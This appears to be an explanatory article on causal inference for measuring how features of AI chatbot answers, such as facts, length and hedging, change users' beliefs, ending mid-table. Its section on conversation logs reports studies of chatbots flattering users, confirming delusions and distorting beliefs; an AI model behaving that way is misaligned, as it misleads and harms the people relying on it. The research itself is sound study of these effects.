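# Which Features of AI Answers Change What Users Believe and Do: Methods for Causal Inference

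## What does it mean for one feature of an answer to cause an effect?

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that tries to separate what produces an outcome from what merely accompanies it. When the suspected cause is a text, researchers call the approach "text as treatment" and study how reading the text changes what people believe or do. Much of the early work used candidate biographies, campaign messages and product reviews. The same methods apply to the answers of large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots. A developer who knows which property of an answer influences readers can train a model to show more or less of it.

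Suppose a person asks a chatbot whether their city should stop requiring parking spaces in new buildings. One possible answer is 60 words long, makes a single checkable claim and sounds friendly. Another is 250 words long, gives nine figures on rents and building costs, and reads like a planning memo. If people who read the second answer agree more that the city should drop the rule than people who read the first, the figures may have persuaded them. But so may the sober tone or the length, since a long answer can look well researched whatever is in it. Because all of these features changed together, comparing the two groups doesn't show how much each contributed.

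### One reader, two answers

Suppose a reader, Ana, would rate her agreement at 58 on a scale from 0 to 100 after the short answer, and at 61 after the long one. Statisticians call these numbers her potential outcomes: the responses she would give to each text, whether or not she ever sees it. The effect on Ana of getting the long text as a whole rather than the short one is the difference, 3 percentage points (pp). Nobody can measure this effect, because Ana reads only one of the answers. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) uses the standard name for this obstacle, the fundamental problem of causal inference.

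Researchers can estimate an average effect over many readers. This average treatment effect is $E[Y(1) - Y(0)]$, where $Y(1)$ is a reader's response to the long answer, $Y(0)$ is the same reader's response to the short one, and $E$ is the average over all readers. To estimate it, researchers flip a coin for each reader to choose the answer. The coin flip is unrelated to readers' prior views, schooling or mood, so with enough readers the two groups match on average in these and in traits nobody measured. Each group's mean response then estimates how the other group would have responded to the same answer, and the difference between the two means estimates the effect.

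Without random assignment, a comparison can easily mislead. Feder and colleagues imagine a forum where posts carry a male or a female icon. The default is male, only experienced users change it, and experienced users write posts that people like more. Posts with a female icon will then get more likes even if the icon has no effect. Experience is a confounder here, a variable that influences both the treatment (the icon) and the outcome (the likes).

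The coin settles the question about the two parking answers taken whole. It leaves the question about the figures open. It determined who read which answer, but no coin determined which answer got the nine figures and which got the friendly tone. Fong and Grimmer, in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* (2023), turned this point into a formal result: random assignment of texts to readers does not, by itself, identify the effect of something inside the texts. ("Identify" is a technical word. An effect is identified if unlimited data of the kind at hand would pin it down.)

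Collecting more texts doesn't solve the problem either. In one of Fong and Grimmer's invented examples, campaign advertisements vary in whether they attack the opponent and whether they discuss policy, and the outcome is turnout. An attack lowers turnout from 40% to 35% among advertisements without policy content, and from 50% to 39% among those with it. Half of all the advertisements discuss policy, so the average effect of an attack is a loss of 8 points. But only a quarter of the attacking advertisements discuss policy, against two thirds of the others, and policy content raises turnout. An experiment with perfect randomization and unlimited readers would therefore show a loss of 10.7 points instead of 8.

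This is a common problem in published work. Fong and Grimmer went through 51 articles with text-based treatments in two leading political science journals from 2015 to 2019. Of the 29 survey experiments among them, they judged that 66% had a design in which some other feature could account for the effect, and 97% used only one text per condition. Real texts show how this happens. Tierney, Katta and colleagues (2025), in *A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text*, print two opinions on gun control that survey participants wrote. One is dogmatic and calls guns "weapons of murder"; the other admits to being unsure and uses no such language. If readers react differently to the two, the cause could be the humility or the missing colour. (Tierney and colleagues went on to run an experiment that varies the humility alone.)

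### What counts as a feature

To study what "facts" in an answer do to a reader, researchers must first define what counts as having them. In this literature a feature is a function, meaning a stated rule that takes a text and returns a value, often 1 for present and 0 for absent. Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018), in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, call it the codebook function, after the codebooks that human coders use to sort documents. Their example is whether a candidate's biography marks the candidate as a lawyer. The rule could be to search for the word "lawyer", to search for a wider set of terms such as "attorney" and "JD", or to have a person read the whole biography and decide. Egami and colleagues insist that there is no single correct rule, since different theories call for different ones. A rule can still fit its label badly, as when a count of numerals is labeled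 "factual content".

The rule for deciding whether an answer has a feature uses only the answer's text. An answer that hedges still counts as hedging if the reader skips the hedge, so the effect of hedging includes its effect on people who skim. In *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Imai and Nakamura (2024) treat readers' perception of the feature as a separate cause, which requires further assumptions to study.

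*Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (Wibisono and Wang, 2026) uses an example to show why one might estimate the effect of a feature rather than of a whole text. An instructor wants a course description that draws more students, and the university has records of past descriptions and enrolments. Almost no description occurs twice, so the records can't support an estimate for any exact paragraph. Such an estimate would be useless anyway, because no one wants every course to carry the same paragraph. The instructor wants to know something coarser, such as whether concrete descriptions draw more students than formal ones. The paper therefore defines turning a feature "on" as a shift in the distribution of texts, so that readers get a text drawn from those that show the feature instead of one drawn from those that don't.

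Wibisono and Wang also separate what a writer can change from what she can't. A statistician describing her Bayesian statistics course can't change its subject to organic chemistry, even if records show that chemistry courses fill up faster. Similarly, the user's question fixes the topic of an AI answer, but the AI can change how many claims it makes, how much it hedges and how long the answer is.

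### Natural and isolated effects

We can describe a text as a pair $(a, r)$, where $a$ is 1 if the text has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and $r$ is the rest of the text. In ordinary writing, $a$ and $r$ are correlated. We use $R_1$ for the kinds of $r$ that appear with the feature and $R_0$ for the kinds that appear without it.

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2023), in *TEXT-TRANSPORT*, define the natural effect as the difference in average response between texts that have the feature and texts that lack it, each with whatever usually comes along:

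$E[Y(1, R_1)] - E[Y(0, R_0)]$

A plain randomized experiment is enough to estimate this effect. *The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) describes how researchers can gather documents with and without the feature, randomly assign one to each reader, and take the difference between the two groups' mean outcomes.

The isolated effect changes the feature and gives the rest of the text the same distribution on both sides. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, write $P^*$ for that common distribution, and with $R^*$ as a draw from it the isolated effect is

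$E[Y(1, R^*) - Y(0, R^*)]$

An invented case shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose many facts add 2 pp to a reader's agreement and a long text adds 3 pp, and the two simply add up. Suppose also that 80% of the factual texts are long, against 20% of the others. With a starting level of 50, average agreement looks like this:

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Few facts | 50 (80% of these texts) | 53 (20%) |
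| Many facts | 52 (20% of these texts) | 55 (80%) |

Readers of factual texts average 0.2 × 52 + 0.8 × 55 = 54.4, and readers of the other texts average 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 53 = 50.6. The natural effect of facts is the difference, 3.8 pp. The isolated effect is 2 pp, the difference within each column of the table. Mistaking the natural effect for the isolated effect would therefore overstate the effect of facts by a factor of almost two.

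Tierney and colleagues show how the two quantities fit together. Add and subtract one hypothetical average, the response to texts that have the feature but whose other properties follow the pattern of texts without it:

$E[Y(1,R_1)] - E[Y(0,R_0)] = \{E[Y(1,R_1)] - E[Y(1,R_0)]\} + \{E[Y(1,R_0)] - E[Y(0,R_0)]\}$

The last bracket is an isolated effect. The bracket before it is the part of the natural effect due to other features. In the example, the hypothetical average, for factual texts of which only 20% are long, is 0.8 × 52 + 0.2 × 55 = 52.6. The natural effect of 3.8 pp therefore consists of 1.8 pp due to length (3 pp times the 60-point gap in the share of long texts) and 2 pp due to the facts themselves.

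The part carried by length is zero if factual and other texts are equally likely to be long, or if length has no effect on the reader. Fong and Grimmer's identification result assumes that one of these conditions holds for every other feature in the text. When neither holds, the natural effect can differ from the isolated effect in sign as well as size. If facts *lowered* agreement by 1 pp in the example, the natural effect would still be positive, at 0.8 pp. The natural effect would also change if a new model wrote long answers to everything, even if readers responded as before, because length would no longer differ between factual and other answers and only the isolated effect would remain.

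An isolated effect can depend on which distribution is chosen as $P^*$. The choice made no difference in the earlier example because we assumed that facts add 2 pp to short and long texts alike, but it matters for Fong and Grimmer's advertisements. There, an attack lowers turnout by 5 points without policy content and by 11 with it. Half of all the advertisements discuss policy, so averaging over the whole collection gives an isolated effect of an 8-point loss. Only a quarter of the attacking advertisements discuss policy, and using their mix gives a loss of 6.5 points. The mix among the other advertisements gives a loss of 9 points, which is the figure used in the decomposition above. All three are legitimate isolated effects, and Lin and colleagues have separate names for the one based on the whole collection and the one based on the texts that have the feature. When features interact,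 as they probably often do in language, an isolated effect is incomplete without a stated $P^*$.

### Which decision needs which

Tierney and colleagues explain who should care about each effect. A social media company that orders a news feed should care about the natural effect. It chooses among existing posts, each with its properties already set, so it doesn't matter to the company which property causes the effect. An author polishing a message should care about the isolated effect, because the author can set each property separately.

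AI developers do both. Suppose a system drafts several answers and shows the user the one with the most facts. In the example above, factual drafts are also longer, so switching from a non-factual draft to a factual one gains 3.8 pp, which includes the effect of the extra length. If the developer instead has an editor add facts to existing answers without lengthening them, or trains the model to give more factual answers of the same length, the gain is 2 pp. A developer who used the natural effect to predict the result of that training would get about half the expected gain.

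The distinction between natural and isolated effects matters more when the aim is to prevent harm. Lin and colleagues consider machine-written texts that contain factual errors and also tend to use inflammatory language. To decide whether to fix the errors, the inflammatory language or both, a developer needs to know the isolated effect of each, because a large natural effect of the errors could come partly or wholly from the inflammatory language.

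Rewarding a model for including facts may well also make its answers longer. The result then depends on how much longer they get, and is neither 2 nor 3.8 pp. The isolated effect is still the right quantity for setting the training target, but the developer needs an isolated effect for each feature that training might change.

### Three conditions

Researchers must make three assumptions to estimate an isolated effect from data. These assumptions are standard in causal inference, but each applies in an unusual way when the treatment is a text.

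Consistency links the notation to the data. It requires that a reader's actual response to a text is the potential outcome for that text, whatever other readers saw, and that a label such as "many facts" doesn't group together versions with different effects. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers*, a guide for medical researchers, gives the example of "starting breastfeeding", which covers mothers who continue for three months and mothers who stop sooner, feeding by breast and by bottle, and exclusive and supplemented breastfeeding. Similarly, "many facts" covers both an answer with nine statistics on rents and an answer with nine dates from the history of parking law. Feder and colleagues point out that random assignment doesn't fix this problem. Lin and colleagues think consistency is the hardest of the three assumptions to satisfy with text, because an analyst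 has to summarize the rest of the text, and any summary leaves out something that readers may respond to.

No unmeasured confounding (also called ignorability) means that nothing outside the analysis influences both whether the feature is present and how the reader responds. With text, confounding can come from the readers or from the text itself. People who choose their own reading may differ in ways that affect the outcome, and randomly assigning texts solves that problem. But random assignment doesn't remove confounding features, which are other properties of the text that vary with the feature under study and also affect the reader, as length did in the example. Fong and Grimmer point out that every possible confounding feature is in the text, whereas in most observational research a confounder may not have been recorded. Researchers can therefore measure any confounding feature they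 think of, though it is still difficult to think of them.

Overlap (or positivity) means that the feature could have been present or absent, whatever the rest of the text. If every long answer in a collection were factual, no comparison within that collection could show the effect of including facts in a long answer. Holding all of the text constant to avoid confounding would violate overlap, because the words determine the feature. As Tierney and colleagues note, two documents with identical words cannot differ in whether they contain facts. Neubrander and colleagues illustrate what to adjust for with product reviews that say "I loved this book!" and "I hated this movie!". If the feature is positive sentiment, the analyst should adjust for the kind of product, since people may buy books and films at different rates, but not for "loved" and "hated", because those words are the treatment.

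A more basic question than overlap is whether the feature can be changed without changing the others. Imai and Nakamura call this separability and illustrate it with two toy collections of sentences. In the first, the feature is a male pronoun and the other relevant property is whether the sentence mentions a lawyer or a doctor. Changing "He is a lawyer" to "She is a lawyer" leaves the profession the same. In the second, the feature is the title "Mr." and the other property is a male pronoun. Changing "Mrs. Park loves her children" to a sentence about Mr. Park also requires changing "her" to "his" if the children are still to be the subject's own, so the edit changes both properties. Imai and Nakamura warn that using a language model to make the edit doesn't guarantee that only the feature will change, since a model has learned which concepts go together and may also change concepts related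 to the one it was told to change.

### Humour without good cheer

Lin and colleagues introduce the isolated effect with humour in film scripts. Funny scripts also tend to contain more positive emotion, so the natural effect of humour includes some of the effect of positive emotion, which the isolated effect is meant to leave out. Two years earlier, in a 2023 paper, the same group chose to study natural effects instead. They wrote that optimism nearly always comes with positive emotion, and that the effect of optimism without it may be hard to interpret. This leaves open whether humour can be separated from positive emotion, or whether the two are inseparable, like "Mr." and "his".

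Whether humour can be separated from positive emotion depends on whether the emotion is in the text or in the reader. Positive emotion in the text is a feature that a rule can detect from the words, and humour can occur without it. The review *Humour as emotion regulation and resource in autism* describes experiments by Samson and Gross, who distinguish benevolent, self-ironic humour from hostile, sarcastic or disparaging humour. In *Poor control of interference from negative content hampers the effectiveness of humour*, Papousek, Lackner and colleagues (2019) showed 100 healthy people wordless jokes, some malicious and some benign. People took longer to judge how amusing the malicious ones were, which the researchers attribute to a conflict between the positive and negative emotions that a joke with a victim evokes. A writer can therefore produce a warm or a sour text, each with or without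 a joke, so overlap is possible.

Fitting the joke to the text makes the treatment less consistent. A joke that fits a warm text is gentle, while one that fits a sour text is usually at somebody's expense. Samson and Gross found that gentle jokes do more to raise positive emotion and reduce negative emotion, so the two kinds seem to be different treatments under one label. An isolated effect of "humour" averages over them, in proportions that $P^*$ sets. It would be more informative to estimate and report separately the effects of gentle jokes in warm texts and sarcasm in sour ones.

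Positive emotion *in the reader* can be a result of the humour. In *Differential effects of stress-related and stress-unrelated humor in remitted depression*, people who used humour to deal with distressing emotions ended up with more positive emotion than they had started with, though the increase was gone within 20 minutes. A non-humorous approach helped them less. No edit to the text can hold this emotion fixed, and trying to do so in the analysis would remove part of the effect being measured. Fong and Grimmer similarly advise that when the tone of a negative advertisement results from attacking someone, the analyst should count it as part of the treatment.

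They also say what to do when a second feature occurs only together with the first. The analyst can measure the second feature and adjust for it, or include it in the definition of the treatment. Including it seems sensible for optimism and positive emotion, and some features of AI answers resemble that pair more than they resemble humour. Adding "probably" to a claim always lowers its stated certainty, so the lower certainty has to count as part of hedging. Facts and length are much easier to separate, because an editor who adds a figure can cut an adjective to keep the length the same.

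## What goes wrong when feature effects are read off recorded conversations?

A developer can sort logged conversations by a feature of the answers and compare how users reacted, but a difference in reactions may not be an effect of that feature. A log of a million conversations costs little and contains the answers, the number of claims in each, and often some sign of the user's reaction. But nobody varied one feature while holding the others fixed, as an editor does when she adds figures to an answer without lengthening it. Nor were the answers assigned at random. When researchers assigned the two parking answers, a coin flip at least decided who read which one. In a log, what the users wrote and how the model responded determined both what each answer contained and who read it.

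### How the reader gets into the text

Users choose the topic, which may be one they are undecided about or one on which they want to hear that they are right. They often choose the model too. In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) imagine a reader who likes concise prose, chooses a model known for it and rates its summaries highly. A reader with other tastes might rate the same summaries lower, so the logged ratings partly depend on who chose the model.

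Users also decide when to stop, which can bias the estimated effect of any feature that analysts count per conversation, such as the number of claims. Someone who agrees after two answers has little reason to stay, while someone who doesn't may argue for ten more turns and see more claims. The number of claims therefore depends partly on whether the user was persuaded, the outcome analysts are trying to explain.

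Meanwhile, the model adapts to the user. It is more likely to give cost figures in reply to "I doubt this would save any money" than to "makes sense, thanks", so users who push back get more facts. A user's prior view or mood therefore affects both the answer, through what the user types, and how much the user's view changes.

An invented case shows how much damage this can do. Suppose each claim adds 0.2 pp to a user's shift towards some position, and does so for everybody. Sceptics argue back and receive 20 claims, while open-minded users receive 5. The two groups would also have shifted by different amounts if the model had made no claims at all:

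| | Shift without claims | Claims received | Shift due to claims | Total shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 2 pp | 20 | 4 pp | 6 pp |
| Open-minded users | 10 pp | 5 | 1 pp | 11 pp |

Fifteen extra claims add 3 pp to the shift, but an analyst who sees only the number of claims and the total shift will find that they go with a shift that is 5 pp smaller. The 8 pp difference between the two kinds of user outweighs the gain, and any difference above 3 pp would give the estimate the wrong sign. A larger log would narrow the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

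Asking users for their views beforehand may not fix this. If the survey sorts them perfectly, overlap fails, because no sceptic received 5 claims and no open-minded user received 20. If the survey mislabels a fifth of each group, some people labeled sceptical did receive 5 claims, but they are the mislabeled open-minded users, and comparing them with the others labeled sceptical gives −5 pp again. The model responds to everything a user types, so the number of claims may track the user's scepticism more closely than a survey answer does. Adjustment needs some variation in the number of claims that is unrelated to the user's views, such as variation from randomness in the model's word choice.

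The bias can also run the other way. Curious users may ask more follow-up questions, receive more claims and be more willing to change their minds, in which case an estimate from the log would be too high. Researchers therefore can't correct the estimate by assuming they know the direction of the bias.

### When the outcome comes from the same transcript

Unlike the example, most logs contain no measurement of the shift, so analysts infer the outcome from what the user wrote. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) did this by having Claude models classify 1.5 million conversations that people held with Anthropic's chatbot Claude in one week of December 2025. The classifiers looked for "disempowerment potential", the researchers' term for signs that a conversation could distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgments or lead the user to act against their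 own values.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs, such as when the chatbot confirms a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in under 1% of those about software development. The design can support these estimates for Claude's users that week, to the extent that the classifiers are accurate. Their accuracy is hard to judge. More than 95% of the labels fell within one level of a human rater's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

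Effects on users are much harder to establish this way. Sharma and colleagues also looked for "actualized" distortion, where the user seems to have adopted a false belief or to regret acting on the chatbot's advice. They found actualized distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations. They regard such rates as probable lower bounds, since many people who regret sending a message that the chatbot drafted never come back to say so. But a classifier that wrongly flagged one conversation in 2,000 would produce about as many cases even if none were real.

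Measuring a cause and an outcome from the same text can also produce a spurious correlation. Users who showed signs of vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis, also showed more signs of actualized distortion. Vulnerability may well make people easier to mislead, but the two would correlate even if it didn't, because users who write at length about their lives give a classifier more evidence of both.

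The transcript also doesn't show whether the chatbot's flattery deepened the user's belief or a belief that was already deepening drew out more flattery. In the most common pattern of distorted belief, users look for validation, the chatbot supplies it, and they build on it. Either direction of causation would produce much the same transcript.

User ratings don't solve this problem. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential had a higher thumbs-up rate than average. Sharma and colleagues note that they can't know how the same users would have rated a different answer. A user who wanted agreement and got it may have given a thumbs-up because they were in a generous mood.

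### The same question with and without a coin

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports an observational study and a randomized trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, so one can be checked against the other. In the observational study, the researchers ran automatic classifiers on 398,707 ChatGPT conversations to find emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. Most of the classifiers detected their cues 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in typed ones. This difference alone doesn't show that talking aloud to a chatbot makes people more emotional.

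The trial assigned people to voice or text for 28 days, and 981 completed it. Phang and colleagues found no clear evidence that voice led to more emotional cues. The chatbot's messages contained more of these cues in text than in either of the two voice versions. The researchers infer that people who want an emotional conversation choose voice.

That is probably most of the explanation, but the trial also differed from everyday use in other ways. It paid participants, asked them for at least five minutes a day and gave many of them a topic to discuss. People in the voice groups could still type, which would shrink any difference. Of the 2,539 recruits, 61% didn't finish.

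The trial's random assignment also protects against confounding only in comparisons between the groups it assigned. Participants who used the chatbot more ended the month lonelier and socialized less, but this result is observational because they chose how much to use it. Those who socialized less at the start tended to use it slightly more (a correlation of −0.09). The researchers adjusted for participants' starting points, but something during the month, such as a breakup, could have made a person both lonelier and keener to chat.

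*Large language models can enhance persuasion through linguistic feature alignment* (Shin and Kim, 2023) began with a correlation in records and followed it with new experiments. The study ran an AI detector on more than 820,000 complaints about financial firms submitted to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the share of complaints that a language model had probably helped write rose from near zero to as much as 5%. Firms granted relief, such as a refund or a corrected record, more often for these complaints than for those that people had probably written alone.

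The size of the difference is unclear. Shin and Kim give the rates as 56.3% for AI-assisted complaints and 36.5% for the others. But their own regression coefficients imply a rate of 43.7% for AI-assisted complaints, which is exactly 100% minus 56.3%. The 56.3% therefore looks like a mistake, and the gap is more likely 7 points than 20. Controlling for the type of complaint and the writer's zip code also shrinks the gap, cutting the coefficient by 40%. Early ChatGPT users may also have kept better records or had stronger cases, which neither control captures.

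Shin and Kim acknowledged that the correlation might not be causal and preregistered two experiments (published their plans in advance). They had ChatGPT edit each of 20 real complaints in three ways, to be clearer, more coherent or more professional. In the first experiment, 210 people rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to offer compensation. Edited complaints averaged 3.52 and unedited ones 2.78. The second experiment, with 400 people who had worked in finance, also found that editing helped.

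Each edited complaint described the same case as its original, so a stronger case can't explain the difference. But the participants weren't spending a firm's money, so the experiments don't show how much of the real gap in relief the editing caused. They show an effect of rewriting by ChatGPT, which can't be attributed to clarity alone because editing for clarity raised perceived coherence (by 1.61 points) and professionalism (by 2.23) more than perceived clarity (by 1.53).

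### What logs can still contribute

Some records do come from randomized experiments. Companies routinely run A/B tests, which show random groups of users different versions of a product. *Words That Matter*, by Lemaire, Yin and Netzer, analyzes such tests from the news site Upworthy, which showed visitors competing headlines and counted clicks. In one example, 6% of visitors clicked the headline with the word "outrage" and 3% clicked its rival. But one headline also says that a policy threatens jobs and the other that it supports families, so the difference in clicks can't be attributed to "outrage" alone. The same problem arose with the figures in the parking answers. When two headlines differed by a single word, the raw gap in clicks agreed with the estimate from a statistical model that adjusts for the rest of the text, but the gap and the estimate diverged as more words differed.

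A chatbot company faces the same limit when it tests two sets of instructions for its model, one of which asks for more facts. The test measures the effect of more facts only if the instructions changed nothing else that users respond to.

When answers were not randomized, an abrupt change of model might serve as a natural experiment. If a company replaces its model overnight, users just before and just after the change should be much alike, so a jump in the outcome would point to the new model. This assumes that nothing else relevant changed at the same time, including who uses the product or rates it. Sharma and colleagues saw disempowerment potential rise in rated conversations around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in 2025. But it rose over several months instead of jumping at the release, and they decline to attribute it to the models. The mix of raters may also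 have changed, because as models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people leave ratings about those mistakes, and other kinds of conversation make up more of the sample.

ChatGPT's release is no easier to use as a natural experiment for complaints. If 5% of complainants used ChatGPT and it raised their chance of relief by 7 percentage points, the overall rate of relief would rise by 0.35 points. Ordinary changes in firms' policies could easily hide an increase that small.

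Jin and Syrgkanis propose combining a log with a small experiment. The company assigns models at random to a few users and records how they rate the answers. From these ratings it learns a scoring rule $s(x, T)$, the average rating of answer $T$ to prompt $x$. It then reruns each model on stored prompts and scores the new answers, so the value of model $m$ for prompt $x$ is

$V(x, m) = E[s(x, T)]$, with $T$ drawn from the answers that $m$ gives to $x$.

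The experiment and the reruns are enough to identify this value. The log only makes the estimate more precise, and the gain can be small. In a test on news summaries, with simulated logs and experiments, the researchers measured how much quality users would lose by following each method's choice of model. With 20 randomized ratings, the loss on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.0170 for the experiment alone and 0.0128 for the best method that used a log of 2,000 entries. With 200 randomized ratings, the experiment alone did slightly better, with a loss of 0.0121 against 0.0128.

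Jin and Syrgkanis's method assumes, among other things, that the user's hidden traits don't affect the answer once the prompt and the model are fixed. This is reasonable for one question and one answer, but they say it fails over several turns, where sceptical users draw out extra facts. Stored prompts are also of little use in longer conversations, because a different first answer would have drawn a different reply from the user. The method estimates the value of whole answers, so a developer who wants the effect of one feature still has to account for the rest of the text.

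*Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs* (Guo, Marmarelis and colleagues, 2024) introduces CausalDANN, a method for estimating the effects of features directly. A language model rewrites each recorded text to change one attribute, for instance to make a post angrier. No one reads the new versions, so a second model, trained on the original texts and the reactions to them, predicts how readers would have reacted. The estimated effect is the average difference between its predictions for the new and the old versions. Because the rewritten texts may be unlike the training texts, the method also trains this second model to represent both kinds of text so similarly that a classifier can't tell them apart. This could remove the attribute under study from the representation, since that attribute is what distinguishes the two kinds of text.

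The method needs rewrites that change only the intended attribute and still resemble the recorded texts. It also assumes no unmeasured confounding, which probably doesn't hold in chatbot logs. In the example above, a predictor trained only on the model's side of the conversation would associate 20 claims with a shift of 6 pp and 5 claims with a shift of 11 pp. For an answer rewritten from 5 claims to 20, it would predict a shift 5 pp smaller, repeating the original mistake. Guo and colleagues tested CausalDANN on partly synthetic data, and in two of their three case studies a language model simulated the readers' reactions, so the tests provide little evidence of how well it would work with real users.

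Logs are more reliable for designing experiments than for estimating effects. They show which features occur together in real answers, and that distribution can serve as the $P^*$ that an isolated effect requires. They can also help researchers decide whom to recruit. Phang and colleagues studied about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Most of them almost never triggered most of the classifiers for emotional cues, but a small number triggered some of the classifiers in more than half of their conversations. A trial that recruited a cross-section of users would include very few people from this smaller group.

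## How can one feature of a text be changed while the rest stays the same?

In a chat log, which features occur together depends on both the user and the model. An experimenter who creates the texts can separate these features, for instance by writing the same answer about parking with and without hedges. But changing a feature requires changing words, and the new words may change something else too. Researchers have tried having people edit the texts, assembling texts from random parts, having a language model rewrite them, and steering a model while it writes.

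### Editing by hand

Tierney and colleagues relied on people for every step of their experiment on intellectual humility. They define humility as respecting other people's beliefs, considering counterpoints and admitting the limits of one's own view. They first taught writers to recognize humble statements and highlight the words that made them humble. Each writer then gave an opinion on gun control, climate change or immigration. The researchers told some writers to show humility and others to avoid it, which produced 176 humble texts and 167 without humility.

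A second group, the editors, received similar training. Each editor reversed the humility of a text while trying to keep everything else the same. Editors could copy and paste the original, which let them keep even its typos. Every original got at least one edit, and about four on average.

Finally, 1,400 evaluators rated the texts on five-point scales. They judged how aggressive, informative and well articulated a text was, how persuasive they found it, how persuasive an undecided person would find it, and how much they would enjoy talking to its author.

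The analysis compares versions of the same text. For original $i$, let $\bar{Y}_i^1$ be the mean rating of its humble versions and $\bar{Y}_i^0$ the mean rating of the others. With $N$ originals, the estimate is

$\hat{\tau} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\bar{Y}_i^1 - \bar{Y}_i^0\right)$

Subtracting one version's result from the other's cancels whatever the versions share, such as their topic and arguments. These shared features might not cancel if the analyst pooled the texts and compared all the humble ones with all the others. Tierney and colleagues imagine that editors produce four edits of each humble original about gun control, but only one edit of every other original. Then 35% of the gun control texts would be humble, against 50% on other topics, and anything readers disliked about gun control texts would make the texts without humility look worse.

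The evaluators also helped to check the edits. After giving their ratings, they learned what intellectual humility is and scored a different set of texts for it from 0 to 100. Tierney and colleagues dropped the 5.95% of edited texts whose humility had moved in the wrong direction, then dropped the originals that no longer had an edited version. This left 1,682 texts and 6,195 evaluations.

Humility made texts seem 0.57 points less aggressive, with a standard error of 0.06. (The standard error measures how far chance typically moves an estimate.) Humility also made texts seem 0.17 points less informative and 0.16 points less persuasive to the reader. The effects on the other three ratings were between −0.08 and 0.03, and chance could explain all of them.

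The effect on aggressiveness is clear. The losses in informativeness and persuasiveness are less certain, because each is only a little over two standard errors and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for testing six outcomes. The persuasiveness result is also based on evaluators' ratings of the text, which don't measure whether it changed their minds.

It is also unclear how well the editors kept the other features fixed, since the check covered only humility. The editor of the dogmatic opinion on gun control kept the phrase "weapons of murder", as intended. But the editor also weakened the demand for gun control by changing "immediately" to "soon", and lengthened the text from 25 words to 38. If humble versions were usually longer, the estimates include an effect of length.

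### Assembling texts from random parts

Researchers can avoid editing by writing interchangeable parts and having a computer randomly choose which ones each reader sees. Fong and Grimmer did this to study American support for the protesters in Hong Kong. They picked seven arguments from speeches in the US Congress. The argument they wanted to test was that the United States had made a commitment to Hong Kong in a 1992 law. The others included the protesters' bravery, the American flags they waved and the threat from China.

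Each text contained two or three arguments. If every text had contained exactly two, adding the commitment argument would always have meant removing another, and the estimate would have combined the effects of both changes. Fong and Grimmer also wrote 100 versions of the commitment argument, which differed in whether they named the law or just mentioned a bill, dated it to 1992 or "some time ago", and referred to freedom or autonomy. With several versions of the other arguments too, the computer could produce 555,660 different texts. Each person read one and rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that the United States should help the protesters.

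The quantity that such a design estimates is the average marginal component effect (AMCE). For argument $k$, with $s$ standing for the rest of the text, it is

$\text{AMCE}_k = \sum_s \left\{E[Y(1, s)] - E[Y(0, s)]\right\} P(s)$

This is an isolated effect. The weights $P(s)$ play the role of $P^*$, and here the researchers know them because they set them.

The commitment raised agreement by 5.2 percentage points in December 2019 (standard error 1.7) and by 2.7 points in a repeat in October 2020 (standard error 1.2). In the first run, every text with three arguments included the commitment, so texts with it were longer on average. In the repeat, Fong and Grimmer randomized the number of arguments separately. Chance could explain the drop between the two estimates. Length probably doesn't explain either result, because each of the other six arguments also made a text longer, and their estimated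 effects averaged slightly below zero.

Having many versions also let Fong and Grimmer test another explanation after the experiment was over. Dates from the 1980s and 1990s occurred more often in texts with the commitment, so the dates might have moved readers. But some versions of the commitment had no date and some of the other arguments had one, so the researchers could adjust for dates without running a new experiment, which they would have needed with a single pair of texts. The estimates barely changed, to 4.7 and 2.5 pp.

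Assembly suits features that come in detachable pieces, such as a statistic or a reply to an objection. Hedging is harder to vary this way because it runs through a whole answer. A researcher could write each of the nine claims in the parking answer twice, once with a hedge and once without, and pick one version of each at random. That gives 2⁹ = 512 possible answers with the same claims in the same order. But some would read oddly because a confident sentence would follow a cautious one for no apparent reason.

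### Rewriting twice

Language models make editing cheap. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) paid about $60 for the model GPT-4o to rewrite 25,000 film reviews and then rewrite the results. They wanted to know what affects the scores that reward models give. Reward models are programs that score a language model's answers during training, so the results describe how these programs respond to a text rather than how people do.

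When given a typical instruction, such as to make a text negative and change nothing else, GPT-4o often changes other things too. In one test, Reber and colleagues examined whether starting a review with a vowel changes its score, which it should not. They scrambled the letters of some words, but only in reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also corrected the spelling without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two versions would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

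The solution was to have GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite so that it started with a vowel again. The spelling stayed correct and the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewritten versions correctly gives an effect of zero.

Simple algebra shows why this works. Let $\tau$ be the effect of the feature, and let $c$ be the effect of all the other changes that rewriting makes, such as corrected spelling. Let $\mu$ be the average response to the original text if it lacked the feature.

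| Version | Feature | Average response |
|---|---|---|
| Original | present | $\mu + \tau$ |
| Rewrite | absent | $\mu + c$ |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | present | $\mu + \tau + c$ |

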